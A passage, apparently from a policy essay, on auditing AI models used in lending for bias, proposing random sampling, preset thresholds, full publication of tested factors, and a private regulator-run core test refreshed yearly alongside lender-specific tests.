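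An independent auditor could limit this by drawing the applications at random, fixing the legal list and the 3-point limit in advance, and publishing every factor tested, including those that showed no gap. Publishing the estimate and its interval would also help, because a pass or fail alone can depend on a trivial difference. The developers of the applicant-tracking system found that their software could put a result in a different category when it fell exactly on a threshold.

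The hardest objection to answer is that regulators need a stable measure. If each lender tests different factors with different prompts, nobody can tell whether one model is fairer than another or whether lending as a whole is improving. To allow comparisons between lenders and years, a regulator could require every lender to run a fixed core test with the same categories, cues, output format and loan applications. The regulator would have to keep those applications private and replace some each year so that developers could not train models to pass. Each lender would then add tests with its own prompt and applications, and a model would have to pass both parts before the lender could use it.
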